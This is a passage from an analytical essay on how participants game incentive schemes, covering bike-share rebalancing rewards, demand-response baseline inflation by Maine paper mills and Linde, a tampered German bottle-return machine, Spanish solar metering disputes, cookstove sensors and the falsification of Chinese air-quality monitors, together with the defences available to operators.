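Most people who worsen a shortage are on their way to work. Freund and colleagues note that morning riders overwhelmingly take bikes from residential areas and leave them in commercial ones, which empties the residential stations and fills the commercial ones. Under the full formula, these commuters would all pay extra for the trip they bought a membership to make, and the company depends on members renewing. If only those who sign up as Angels were charged, they would have a reason to leave the programme or make the harmful trips on somebody else's account.

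So operators tend to set the minimum score for a ride at zero. In the Bay Area sister scheme, according to Lyft's *Earning points with Bike Angels*, a ride earns 0 points if it starts at a station short of bikes or ends at one short of docks. In New York, according to Person, such a ride also ends the rider's streak of multiplied points. This is a small penalty, but only for riders who have a streak, and they can avoid it by finishing the outward trips before the scores reset.

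The best distribution of bikes also changes during the day. Riders on the Upper West Side need bikes in the morning and empty docks in the evening, while riders in Midtown need the reverse. Someone who moves a bike uptown early in the morning and back down in the late afternoon may have helped twice and deserve to be paid twice, even though the bike ends up where it started. The theorem can allow for this if the state includes the time of day. But then Φ also changes while nobody is riding, and the operator has to decide who pays for that change.

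A simpler rule bases each ride's reward on the scores at that moment, which riders can exploit if the scores ignore later demand. A rider could take bikes from a residential station at five in the morning, when hardly anyone wants them, and return them at half past seven for a high reward. Scores that account for later demand reduce this opportunity. Freund and colleagues look 9 to 15 hours ahead when they plan rebalancing, and a score computed that way at five would already include the morning's commuters.

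### Partial remedies

Several fixes make flipping harder without charging anyone. After the security writer Schneier (2024) described the flip in *Hacking the "Bike Angels" System for Moving Bikeshares*, one reader suggested resetting the scores at random times. That would disrupt the riders' schedule, but a team could still empty a station and wait for the new offers to appear in the app. Another reader made a better suggestion, which was to pay less for filling an empty station when a full one is close by. This targets the one-block flip directly, and it fits the payment more closely to the harm, since an empty station matters less when a rider can walk a block to a full one. Flippers would have to use stations further apart, so each trip would take longer.

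When a station's score depends partly on its past conditions, as Lyft's scores now do, a team must keep the station empty for longer before the score changes. But the score also responds more slowly to real shortages, which partly undoes the 2017 improvement. Person found that some stations now tend to have positive or negative scores regardless of how many bikes they hold. A score learned from past trips can also reflect the flippers' own trips, unless the operator removes those trips from the data first.

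Schneier would look for flipping in the ride data and ban those responsible. This should be fairly easy, because few honest riders move dozens of bikes back and forth between the same two stations. One of Schneier's readers objected that any arrangement of bikes can arise innocently. A single snapshot of the stations can have an innocent explanation, but one is much less likely when the records show that the same seven accounts emptied a station and refilled it 15 minutes later.

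Operators can also build the round-trip test into the payment by paying each account only for the net number of bikes it moves in a day. For example, they would count the bikes an account moved from Seventh Avenue to Broadway and the bikes it moved back, and pay only for the difference. An Angel who took six bikes out and six back would earn nothing, and no commuter would owe anything. Where demand reverses between morning and evening, netting over a full day would cancel payment for useful trips. Netting over an hour or two would preserve payment for most of those trips and still catch riders who switched direction every 15 minutes.

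Teams can get around netting by dividing the work. If four riders only go east and three only go west, each account has trips in only one direction. The operator could net all the Angels at a pair of stations together, as Lyft's ban on flipping "in concert" implies. But then an honest rider who moved ten bikes to an empty station could lose the reward because strangers moved them back.

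## Setting a baseline that participants cannot raise

Lyft can count the bikes at a station before and after each ride, but a scheme that pays people for electricity they did not use has to compare their meter reading with an estimate of what they would have used otherwise, called a baseline. The power industry calls such schemes *demand response*. When electricity is scarce or expensive, a grid operator pays users to draw less than their baseline, which can save the cost and emissions of running extra power stations. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had 12,390 megawatts (MW) of demand response in 2022, about a tenth of its peak load, according to Utility Dive.

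Operators usually calculate the baseline from a user's own recent consumption. *Money for Nothing* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) describes a typical rule from 2011. PJM, the grid operator for Philadelphia and much of the eastern United States, took a user's last five ordinary weekdays, dropped the lowest and averaged the other four, hour by hour. It left out *event days*, when it was already paying that user to cut back. If event days counted, a factory that made real cuts would lower its own baseline and earn less each time. But without them, the baseline depends entirely on days when the factory earns nothing by saving electricity and may gain by wasting it.

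Suppose a paper mill needs 20 MW and generates 15 MW itself, so it draws 5 MW from the grid. During the baseline days it turns its generator down to 5 MW and draws 15 MW. Then it goes back to normal, and the operator pays it for a 10 MW reduction. At $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), for 8 hours a day over 20 days, it receives:

10 MW × 8 hours × 20 days × $100 = $160,000

The paper machines used 20 MW throughout, and the meter was accurate every day. If the baseline covers five days, the mill has to buy an extra 400 MWh to inflate it. At $100 per MWh, that costs $40,000, minus what the mill saves on fuel.

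### Two paper mills in Maine

In 2007, two Maine paper mills did almost exactly this. The details come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, especially its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services, a consulting firm that advised the larger mill.

That mill, Rumford Paper, used about 95 MW, and its own 110 MW generator usually supplied nearly all of it. Richard Silkman, who ran the consulting firm, proposed that the mill join a demand-response programme run by ISO New England, the region's grid operator. The programme based a new participant's baseline on its first five business days. On each of those days, Rumford's draw from the grid rose to 30–45 MW shortly before the programme's hours began at 7 a.m. and fell back to 5–10 MW when they ended at 6 p.m. The extra electricity cost about $120,000,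 which Silkman had told the mill it would earn back within a week. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day, so after intermediaries took their 15%, Rumford needed about four days to recover the cost.

The other mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, was much smaller. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln, the mill used about 20 MW and normally took about 16 MW of that from the grid. It turned a generator down by 3 MW during the baseline hours, which cost about $10,000, and brought in $5,015 on its first day.

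These baselines should have fallen back toward normal use, because after the first five days ISO New England updated each one daily by blending in the latest meter reading. If each new reading had counted for a tenth of the updated baseline, for instance, the 15 MW baseline in the example above would have dropped to 14 MW after one normal day and to about 8.5 MW after ten.

But ISO New England skipped the baseline update on any day when it accepted the participant's offer to cut back. Participants made their offers a day ahead and named the lowest price they would take, which had to be at least $50 per MWh. The market price was nearly always higher, so ISO New England nearly always accepted an offer at the minimum. The two mills made such offers on almost every working day for six months. Each accepted offer earned a payment and kept the inflated baseline in place for another day. Offering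 the minimum price did not reduce the payment, because ISO New England paid the market price for every accepted offer.

Lincoln missed the deadline on five days, and its offers failed on two others. By February 2008 its baseline had fallen from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW, which removed about half of the inflation. A new generator that the mill began testing in November may explain part of the drop.

ISO New England stopped the practice in February 2008 by tying the minimum offer to fuel prices, which almost immediately raised it from $50 to $121. Offers then failed on ordinary days, so those days counted towards the baseline. When ISO New England announced its plans in January, Silkman had warned Rumford's managers that there would be "many" days on which offers failed and the baseline adjusted.

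### What the mills and the consultant paid

| | Rumford | Lincoln | Silkman and his firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of inflating the baseline | $120,000 | $10,000 | none |
| Received from the programme | $2,836,419 | $379,016 | $166,841 |
| Penalty ordered or agreed | $10 million | $5 million | $8.75 million |
| Final settlement, including money returned | $3,036,419 | claims in a bankruptcy | $1,475,000 |

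Silkman and his firm denied fraud. They argued that no rule told participants how to run their own generators during the baseline days, and that Rumford's purchases fluctuated so much that it had no normal baseline. They said ISO New England had the meter data all along and, after a generator failure in November 2007, had even told the mill to restore its July baseline. They blamed the fixed minimum price, which kept the baseline from adjusting. They also pointed out that electricity markets often pay for things that companies would do anyway, such as keeping nuclear plants available.

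FERC replied that the programme needed no explicit ban, because participants only had to run their plants as usual. ISO New England had not known how the mill produced its July readings when it told the mill to restore them. Rumford had turned down its generator only during the programme's hours, which made no economic sense except as a way to raise the baseline. The defence has no good answer to this last point. But it was right about the minimum price, and a designer can learn more from that than from who was at fault.

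Silkman and the firm turned down a hearing before an administrative judge and chose an immediate decision that FERC would have to enforce in court. After FERC issued its orders in August 2013, their spokesman told Portland Press Herald that they had not had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses. In January 2019 a federal court in Maine rejected their argument that FERC had sued too late, as Akin Gump's *FERC Wins Statute of Limitations Fight in Market Manipulation Enforcement Case* describes. They settled in November 2020. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists penalties of $708,159 for the firm and $600,000 for Silkman, on top of the $166,841 that the firm had to give back. Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reports that they had seven years to pay, so the last instalment is due about 20 years after the baseline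 days.

Both mills' owners went bankrupt. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It accepted a $10 million penalty, but FERC settled for the money Rumford had received plus $200,000 because of the bankruptcy. Lincoln contested its case until it began liquidating its assets. The *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) ranked FERC's $5 million penalty behind other creditors' claims, and FERC thought Lincoln was unlikely to pay in full. None of these cases reached a trial on whether the conduct was fraud.

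In 2013 FERC also settled a smaller case with Enerwise, a company that enrolled electricity users in PJM's demand-response programmes. The case concerned Camden Yards, the Baltimore baseball stadium, which FERC's staff said had raised its electricity use before a scheduled reduction.

### Linde's seven-day spikes

Other grid operators still used similar rules after ISO New England fixed its own. The clearest recent case began in 2017 at an Indiana plant where the gas company Linde uses up to 330 MW to separate air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), MISO calculated the plant's baseline from ordinary days within the previous 45 days. Linde therefore could not freeze a baseline for six months, as the mills had done, but it could inflate the baseline again every few weeks.

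Linde calculated that the best length for a spike in electricity use was seven days, because that set the baseline for both weekdays and weekends. The inflated baseline would then last for the other 38 days of the 45-day period. Between December 2019 and February 2022, Linde's periods of high use averaged 6.5 days and its paid periods averaged 41. Linde planned the plant's schedule in advance, made offers to match, and did not change the schedule when MISO accepted them.

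Until 2020, Linde mostly chose when to run its equipment hard and when to run it slowly. It then began running some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the gases it had distilled back into the air. Releasing the gases did little damage because they had come from the air, but the electricity was wasted and generating it produced emissions. Like the refrigerant plants that made extra waste gas to destroy, Linde was causing the harm that the scheme was meant to reduce.

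Linde agreed to give back $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the local utility, which had submitted Linde's offers, gave back $7.7 million. Neither admitted nor denied a violation. In the settlement, FERC relied on a rule that anyone selling energy to MISO must respond when MISO tells them to change their output, which Linde had not done. FERC did not accuse Linde of fraud. A failure to respond is easier to prove than an intention to deceive, which is a good reason to write such a duty into a scheme's rules.

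The penalty was less impressive as a deterrent. A firm that gains $48.5 million, and has to pay $59 million if FERC catches it, still profits on average unless its chance of getting caught is above 82%. This calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to the firm's reputation and the cost of the spikes themselves.

A few months earlier, the steelmaker Big River Steel and its utility had settled similar charges about the same programme for $27 million. Some other recent cases had little to do with baselines. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* includes a settlement with the demand-response company Voltus, which FERC's staff accused of registering customers without their knowledge, something a better baseline formula would not have caught. In the largest case, in April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty because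 their energy-efficiency project lacked additionality, meaning it had not caused any reduction in energy use.

### How common baseline inflation is

FERC's cases can't show how many participants inflate their baselines, because its investigators see only those that attract attention. Chen and Kleit looked for signs of inflated baselines among all 71 participants that made paid reductions in the Philadelphia area between January 2010 and August 2011.

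One test for baseline manipulation uses the weather. Suppose an office building draws 10 MW on four hot days, when prices are high, and would draw 8 MW on a cool fifth day, when prices are low. A participant responding to prices will offer to cut back on the hot days. One that wants to be paid without cutting back will wait until the hot days form its baseline, then make an offer on the cool day. PJM will pay it for a 2 MW reduction caused by the weather. A participant would otherwise have little economic reason to make offers on low-price days but not on high-price ones.

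Chen and Kleit found that participants used such opportunities more over time, and that experienced participants used them most. They also found that baselines could be systematically higher than participants' estimated consumption, especially for experienced participants, and attributed this to likely manipulation.

The baselines probably were too high, but the evidence that participants inflated them deliberately is weaker. The data covered only the hours of paid reductions, so Chen and Kleit had to estimate what each participant would otherwise have used, and they couldn't see participants' offer prices. Part of the gap can also arise without manipulation. If a user draws 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 MW on five days, the average is 10 MW, but PJM's rule drops the lowest day and averages the rest, which gives 10.5 MW. Participants whose baselines happened to be high also had more reason to stay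 in the programme and become experienced.

The temptation to raise the baseline has grown since the study. PJM was then deducting part of the retail electricity rate from its payments, but from April 2012 it paid the full market price, as FERC had ordered.

### What an extra kilowatt-hour earns

Ellman and Xiao, in *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, worked out in 2019 how much a customer gains by using more electricity on an ordinary day. In their model the baseline is the average of the last N ordinary days, and the operator pays r for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) below it. One extra kWh on one of those days raises the baseline by 1/N. If that day is still in the baseline for M future events, on average, then the extra kWh earns:

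M × r ÷ N

It is worth using the extra kWh whenever this is more than it costs.

An operator might hope to weaken the incentive by averaging over more days. That doesn't work if events occur at a steady rate. With twice as many days in the baseline, each day counts half as much but stays in for twice as long, so N cancels out. Away from the end of the season, the formula simplifies to:

gain per extra kWh = r × (event days ÷ ordinary days)

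The ratio of event days to ordinary days differed enormously between schemes.

| Case | Event days | Ordinary days | Gain per extra kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer programme in the model | 3 | 147 | 0.02 × r |
| Linde's planned cycle | 38 | 7 | 5.4 × r |
| Rumford (approximate) | 130 | 5 | 26 × r |

Rumford's actual figures are close to this. ISO New England paid a total of $3.34 million for the mill's supposed reductions, about 28 times what the mill spent on extra electricity.

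The summer programme resembles one that the utility Consolidated Edison runs in New York, which pays $3 per kWh. At that rate, using an extra kWh during the baseline hours on an ordinary day earns about 6 cents. Ellman and Xiao's imaginary customer can shift 1 kWh into those hours with a battery, losing 2 cents' worth of electricity, or run appliances needlessly at 20 cents per kWh. The customer will therefore use the battery every day and leave the appliances off.

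That changes if the customer can predict when events are likely. Suppose the forecast is for two very hot days, each with an even chance of an event. The customer can expect one event on average. With a five-day baseline, each extra kWh used just beforehand then earns $3 ÷ 5 = 60 cents, which makes it profitable to run the appliances too.

The model assumes that customers know the odds and always choose the most profitable option, which few households would bother to do. It measures how strong the incentive to cheat is, not how many customers act on it. But Ellman and Xiao also point to evidence from randomised trials and legal settlements that real customers have gamed their baselines. In their simulations, a customer who could inflate the baseline was paid more but delivered no more real reduction than one who couldn't.

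An operator can reduce the temptation to raise baselines by holding fewer events, choosing the event days itself, or paying less for each kWh of recorded savings, although lower pay also discourages honest reductions. It can also stop basing baselines on participants' own recent consumption.

### Using other people as the baseline

The operator could compare each participant's consumption with that of similar users it did not call on that day. A heatwave or a cool day changes consumption in both groups, so participants are not paid for a drop caused by the weather. A single household can hardly raise this baseline. If it wastes 1 kWh while in a comparison group of 1,000, the average rises by a thousandth of a kWh, and any extra payment goes to other people.

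This approach needs many similar users. Households with air conditioners meet that condition, but Rumford, with its 110 MW generator, had no comparable users. Individual payments can also be very inaccurate, since a family on holiday will appear to have made a large reduction. And a company that manages thousands of batteries could control enough of the comparison group to shift the group's average.

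People who volunteer also differ from those who don't. The Chinese manufacturers that joined the Clean Development Mechanism, for instance, tended to be growing fast. The operator can avoid this problem by comparing volunteers with each other. On a hot afternoon, it might call on nine in ten of them, chosen at random, and use the rest as the comparison group. It would lose about a tenth of the reduction on a day when it needs as much as possible, but its baseline would come from people who signed up for the same scheme, faced the same weather and didn't know in advance whether they would be called.

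Randomising event days is less useful. It would stop customers from preparing, but the grid needs reductions on its worst days, which anyone with a weather forecast can guess. Either kind of lottery requires the operator to decide who cuts back and when. The mills and Linde in effect picked their own event days by making offers that the operator was almost certain to accept.

### Agreeing the baseline in advance

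Large electricity users can instead agree to reduce their demand to a fixed level, called a *firm service level*, whenever the grid operator calls. If a factory's level is 5 MW, the operator only has to check that the meter shows 5 MW or less. It doesn't need to estimate how much the factory would otherwise have used.

The operator still has to decide how much the promise is worth, but now it does so when the contract is signed. A promise to drop to 5 MW frees up 10 MW if the factory would normally draw 15 MW, and nothing if it would normally draw 5 MW. MISO therefore tests whether customers can make the drop. *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (Troutman Energy Report, 2025) describes the testing rules that FERC accepted in late 2025. One way for such a customer to pass is to start the test at or above its maximum demand in certain hours and finish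 at or below its firm service level. This proves that the customer can cut its use, but not that its use would have been high without the test, because the customer could switch on idle equipment beforehand.

A stricter version makes participants buy their baseline. The mill in the first example could declare any baseline, but it would have to pay for that much electricity every day and could then sell back what it didn't use. If it declared 15 MW and drew 5 MW, it would pay $8,000 a day for the extra 10 MW and get $8,000 back at the same price. It would gain nothing, like a bike rider who pays for emptying a station and earns the same for refilling it. If the price rose to $300 on a hot day, the mill could make money by selling back electricity it had bought at $100, but so could anyone else who had bought in advance. If the price fell, the mill would lose money.

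This removes the reward for exaggerating, and it suits factories that already plan their use and buy electricity in advance. Households would find it much harder because they would have to predict their consumption and accept the risk of a wrong guess, and many would not sign up.

### Fixing the baseline in the past

Since 2024, most new developments in England have had to achieve a *biodiversity net gain*, which means leaving habitats worth at least 10% more than before, in units calculated by an official formula. The developer's reward is permission to build. Developers gain from a low baseline, because the worse the site's condition at the start, the less habitat they have to provide. A landowner might therefore clear the trees before applying.

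To prevent this, the law sets a cutoff date of 30 January 2020, the day the government introduced the bill in Parliament. If someone has damaged a habitat since then without planning permission, the calculation uses the habitat's value before the damage. Suppose a wood was worth 20 units and the owner cut it down, leaving land worth 4. The developer has to provide 22 units, rather than the 4.4 that would be required without the rule, so clearing the wood doesn't reduce the requirement.

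Nobody can change what was growing in January 2020, but people can dispute it. An old aerial photograph will show that a wood has disappeared, but it may not settle whether a field was a wildflower meadow or ordinary grass. Developers also still benefit from damage done before the baseline date. The date has to be no later than the day people learn of the rule, because announcing a future date would give landowners time to clear their land first.

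A fixed baseline date works better for habitats than for electricity, because a wood that nobody touches will be much the same five years later, while a factory may have replaced half its machines. A mill with a baseline from 2020 could collect payments indefinitely for equipment it had since scrapped. The scheme's operator can update the baseline to prevent this, but if participants know when the next update is coming, they can inflate their consumption beforehand.

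## Guarding against false readings from devices the participant controls

Using a fixed past period as the baseline protects only one of the two numbers in the payment rule. The other is the current reading, which often comes from a device in the participant's shop, home or pocket. The Maine paper mills had to buy electricity to raise their baselines because their meters were accurate, but a participant who can make the device give false readings doesn't have to buy anything.

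### One bottle, 177,451 deposits

German law puts a 25-cent deposit on single-use drinks containers. A shop refunds the customer, usually through a return machine, and then reclaims the money from the producer or importer that first collected it. *The interface*, published by DPG, the company that organises the system, explains that the machine reads the container's item number and creates an electronic record while it destroys the container. The system handles about 18 billion containers a year. According to the glossary in the system's rules (DPG 2016), the shop's claim is a summary of the machine's records, so nobody counts the containers again before the shop gets its money.

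A 37-year-old drinks dealer in Cologne altered the recycling machine in the basement of his shop so that it issued a receipt for a bottle without crushing it. According to Oddity Central's *German Man Cheats Recycling Machine Out of Over $47,000*, he put the same bottle through 177,451 times and collected €44,362.75, at 25 cents each time. A court sentenced him to ten months in prison. Resource Recycling (2016), a trade publication, reports the same prison term and matching rounded figures.

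Each record meant that the machine had accepted a valid bottle, but the deposit system counted it as one more bottle returned and crushed. The item numbers would not have exposed the difference, because they identify a product and not an individual bottle. Returning one bottle of cola a thousand times produces the same item numbers as returning a thousand bottles of the same cola once each.

The total number of returns didn't reveal the fraud either. His false returns were about one in 100,000 of the containers the system handles in a year. For illustration, if customers failed to return even 2% of containers, 360 million deposits would go unclaimed, so false claims on this scale would never push returns above sales. DPG noticed nothing until a detective received an anonymous tip.

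The dealer had spent about €5,000 on the alteration and recovered that money after 20,000 returns. After that, each return took only his time. At ten seconds a bottle, all the returns would have taken 493 hours and earned him about €80 an hour after expenses. Altering a device often involves a large expense at the start and very little for each false reading afterwards.

The detective thought the system was probably losing millions of euros to such schemes, and the dealer's lawyer said that her client had copied the idea. Neither claim is a measurement, and the lawyer had an obvious reason to say that her client hadn't invented the scheme. At least one other case was much larger. The Local reported on the trial in Bochum of a 27-year-old shop manager accused of altering two machines in the same way and defrauding the system of €1.2 million. At 25 cents each, that would be 4.8 million returns.

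### What a signature proves

A digital signature is the standard protection for data from a device that somebody else controls. The device stores a secret number, its private key, and the operator has a matching public key. For each record m, the device calculates a signature s, and the operator checks it:

s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes a single digit of a signed record, the signature check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly calculate a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows that the record came from a device with that key and that nobody has edited it since it was signed.

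A valid signature doesn't show that the record is true. The signing formula takes the record as given, so the signature is valid even if the record says a bottle was crushed when it is intact. Similarly, a phone counts steps by detecting movement, so a cradle that rocks the phone will produce a step count, and an app can sign that count as securely as any other.

The security rules for return machines (DPG 2016) leave a gap before the record is signed. The machine's sensor reads the barcode and the deposit mark, and its software compares them with a list of valid products. If they match, the container goes to the compactor, which crushes it. The software adds the time and the machine's details and signs the record only after the compactor signals success. The signature protects the record from then on, but the record's accuracy still depends on the compactor's signal being true, and the document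 expressly excludes the machine's mechanics from its requirements.

These rules took effect in October 2016, about two months before reports of the Cologne sentence, so they may not have applied to the dealer's machine. They still show which risks worried the system's designers. On a scale from 0 to 8, the designers rated the risk of someone forging the compactor's signal at 5. They rated the risk of someone stealing the private key at 7, or 8 if the thief also manipulated the central database. The dealer didn't need the key, since he could get the machine to create records for him.

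Signing is still worthwhile, because without it a shop could copy one line of a file 177,451 times in a few seconds. To fake signed readings, somebody has to put a bottle into the machine each time or extract the key. Signing therefore makes manipulation as hard as deceiving the sensor, and a designer has to ask how hard that is.

The key also needs protection, because anyone who copies it can sign invented readings on a laptop, and the operator will attribute them to the device. A participant can also submit the same genuine record twice, so DPG's rules require tamper-proof time stamps and a response when the same item number is entered into the software repeatedly.

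### Solar power at midnight

An electricity meter at a solar plant records how much power the plant sends to the grid, and when. It can't detect whether the power came from sunlight. Spain paid a premium for solar electricity, so a plant owner could in principle run a diesel generator behind the meter and collect the premium on its output.

In 2010 the newspaper El Mundo found signs that some owners were doing this. The Ecologist's *Spanish nighttime solar energy fraud ‘unlikely in UK’* reported that plants had sold 4,500 megawatt-hours of electricity as solar between midnight and seven in the morning from November to January. The government asked Spain's energy regulator, the National Energy Commission, to investigate.

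The regulator found no evidence of fraud, though people still tell this as a story about fraud. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Spain’s National Energy Commission finds no evidence of “night-time PV fraud”* gives the regulator's explanations. Some meters had the wrong time, so electricity generated at midday appeared as midnight output. Officials had classified some wind farms as solar plants. Other plants reported totals over such long periods that it was hard to separate day from night. Rounding could account for a further 1.1 gigawatt-hours of the 750 that solar plants generated in February and March, or about 0.15%.

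The regulator's president, Maria Teresa Costa, was calling for cuts to renewable premiums at the time, so she had no obvious wish to protect the industry. The four big power companies in the region of Castile and León had also dismissed the accusations. But Costa said she was shocked at how badly some plants were measured, and poor measurement makes it harder to establish either guilt or innocence. The investigation shows that the night-time figures weren't proof of fraud, but it can't rule out that an owner ran a generator at some point.

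The night-time test was weak in any case, because a diesel generator running at noon would pass it. A stricter test compares a plant's output with its panels and the weather. Panels rated at 100 kilowatts can't produce more than about 500 kilowatt-hours from the equivalent of five hours of full sun, so a higher reading means that the plant has another source of power or a faulty meter. To set the limit for a cloudy day, the operator needs local sunshine data as well as the panels' rating, and the owner could still add diesel power up to that limit.

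Later inspections suggested that the main problem was plants starting late, not the meters. CleanTechies, a trade blog relaying figures from El Mundo, reported on 4,016 inspections by the regulator. Three out of four solar parks broke the law because they were not operating when the subsidies arrived and started producing much later than agreed. A meter's first readings could have settled when a plant was ready, if anyone had looked at them. The inspectors also found broken seals on the production meters of 671 parks. If this second-hand account is right, anyone relying on those seals had a serious problem. A broken seal shows that somebody could have reached the meter, but not who broke it or whether the readings changed.

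### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident hardware | Opening the device without leaving a trace | Deceiving the sensor from outside; seals that nobody inspects |
| Signed data | Inventing or editing records | False input to the sensor; copied keys |
| Cross-checks between neighbouring devices | Readings that don't fit their surroundings | Copied readings; one owner with many devices |
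| Caps per account | Large claims from one participant | Cheating up to the cap; extra accounts |
| Destroying the token | Claiming twice for the same item | A participant who controls the destruction |

*Tamper-evident hardware* depends on someone visiting to inspect it. Under the certification rules for German return machines (DPG 2016), certifiers inspect a sample of each type of machine in shops once a year. For the better-protected classes, they must look for manual changes that could keep a container out of the compactor, and they may not limit themselves to the safeguards the manufacturer lists. This is sensible because the list covers only tricks the manufacturer has already thought of, but the inspection helps only with the machines in the sample. Certifiers check the software at the manufacturer's premises and not in every shop they visit. Manufacturers must also report suspicious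 signs, such as visible changes to the fastenings of important parts. This brings in repair technicians, who see far more machines than an inspector does.

*Cross-checks between neighbours* suit schemes that pay people to host sensors. Suppose a host keeps a weather station indoors but registers it on a hillside. It reports 19°C, while five nearby stations report between 11.8 and 12.4°C. The operator can withhold payment when a station differs too much from the median of its neighbours. The host can then copy a neighbour's published temperature and add a little random variation, so the reading looks plausible but adds no new information. Someone who owns three of the five neighbouring stations can also set the median.

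Helium, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency to host radio hotspots, ran into the second problem. Its hotspots confirmed one another's locations by picking up one another's signals. Some owners kept several hotspots together, registered them at addresses spread across an area, and collected rewards for coverage that didn't exist. The check relied on neighbouring devices belonging to different people.

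Cross-checks can also punish honest hosts. An air-quality sensor beside a burning rubbish heap should disagree with the others, and its readings are the ones the operator most needs. In a remote place there may be no neighbours to compare, although that is where an extra sensor adds most. Operators can deal with some of this by sending someone to look at an outlier before they refuse to pay, but visits cost money, and avoiding them was the reason for using cheap sensors. (Officials who tamper with the surroundings of public monitoring stations exploit a related weakness.)

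*Caps* limit losses but don't detect cheating. An app that pays for at most 10,000 steps a day loses little to one phone in a cradle, but the owner can add more phones and accounts. A cap for bottle machines has to be high enough for the busiest honest shop, so a quiet shop has plenty of room to cheat. The operator could instead base each shop's cap on its past returns, but shops could then inflate their returns, as electricity users inflated their baselines. DPG requires its machines to produce a daily electronic log of settings, events and returns, which at least lets it compare similar machines.

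Caps work better with inspections than alone, because a cap can slow the cheating until an inspection stops it. The Cologne dealer needed 20,000 false returns to recover his €5,000. At ten seconds each, that takes 56 hours, so a yearly inspection would come far too late. If a cap held him to 50 false returns a day, he would need 400 days, and an inspector who visited every machine once a year would find the alteration before he recovered his money.

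*Destroying the token* is the strongest protection when there is something to destroy. The audit checklist for German machines (DPG 2016) requires a machine to reject all ten crushed containers an auditor feeds it, so an owner can't claim for a bottle again once it is flat. The dealer got round this because he owned the machine that was supposed to crush the bottle. Sending containers to a sorting plant run by someone else would have removed that opportunity, but it would have required transport and trust in the plant.

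Another option is to give every bottle its own code and cancel that code in a central database after the first refund. The dealer's second attempt would then have failed, whatever he had done to the compactor. The remaining weakness is that somebody could photograph the codes on full bottles in a supermarket and claim the deposits before the buyers did, although the buyers would complain when the machine rejected their bottles.

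The token also has to be closely tied to the harm. Even if Hanoi had burned every tail it bought, the tailless rats would have gone on breeding. With electricity, distance or steps there is no token, so the operator has to rely on the other defences.

### Measuring cookstoves instead of asking about them

Sensors in participants' homes can still be much better than questionnaires, which are often the alternative. Carbon projects give clean stoves to households that cook over wood or dung, and earn credits for the fuel saved. Many of these projects have estimated stove use by asking the cooks. Cooks forget, and they may give the answer they think a visitor wants, particularly if the visitor gave them the stove.

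Ramanathan and colleagues ran a 17-month field study of 456 households in India, described in *Wireless sensors linked to climate financing for globally affordable clean cooking* (2017). Wireless sensors recorded when the clean stoves were hot, and the project paid the women who did the cooking according to that measured use.

The approach has since entered the carbon market. In 2021 Gold Standard, which certifies carbon credits, published a crediting method for cooking devices with metered use. Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya compared it with older methods in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024). They estimated that the projects in their sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have, compared with about 1.5 times as many under the metered method. Metering explains only part of the difference, because the estimates also depend on assumptions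 such as how much of the wood would have grown back.

A hot stove shows only that somebody lit it. The family may still cook half its meals over the old fire, which a sensor on the new stove can't detect. Someone could also heat an empty stove to earn the payment, but she would still have to buy or gather fuel and tend the flame. Faking an hour of use therefore takes nearly as much fuel and effort as an hour of real use, whereas each false bottle return took the dealer a few seconds.

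## Placing and timing monitors so that they cannot be worked around

An operator can also take readings from an instrument that belongs to somebody else, such as a government air-quality station or a satellite, so that participants have no device of their own to alter. But the instrument usually covers only one place or certain times of day. Participants who know where or when it measures can clean the air only at that spot, or hold off polluting until the measurement is over.

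The best-documented cases don't involve credits. Chinese officials were protecting their careers, Indian farmers were avoiding fines, and someone in Paris may have been trying to win a bet. Their methods still matter for credit schemes because how hard a monitor is to manipulate depends on the instrument, not the prize. Blocking an air inlet takes the same effort whether it leads to a promotion or a payment. But the size of the prize affects how many people try, so these cases can't show how often participants in a credit scheme would do the same.

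### What automation improved in China

China's central government evaluates local officials partly on air quality, and it used to rely on those officials to report the readings. Around 2014 it began to automate the monitoring stations so that they sent measurements directly to Beijing.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured the effect of automation. They used news reports to find the day each of 123 cities automated its stations, 654 in all, and compared readings just before and after. Real pollution changes with the weather and the season, but it would not be expected to jump on the day a city connects its monitors, especially when that day differs between cities. Reported levels of PM10, which are airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. If the whole rise came from ending under-reporting,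 cities had been reporting 100 micrograms for every 135 in the air.

Under-reporting was widespread. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that readings rose in more than 70% of the cities, although the rise was statistically significant in only 33 of them. An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

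The jump might instead have come from a real change in the air. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, checked this with satellite measurements of haze and found no jump across the full sample. They also repeated the original analysis with different weather data, and the result held. The satellite data can't rule out that some new instruments read higher than the old ones, but that wouldn't easily explain why the size of the jump varied with a city's income.

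False readings had also misled the public. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%, presumably because people learned how bad their air was.

### Cotton in the samplers

Automation stopped officials from changing a figure after the instrument had produced it. They could still change the air that went in.

In February 2016, the air monitoring station in Chang'an district, one of 13 state-controlled stations in Xi'an, north-west China, moved to the roof of a university building. A contractor maintained the station, and district staff had no right to enter it. But according to a summary of the court record in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, Li Sen, who headed the district's air monitoring, used the move to get a key and memorise the password. He and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers. The cotton filtered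 out particles before the instrument could measure them.

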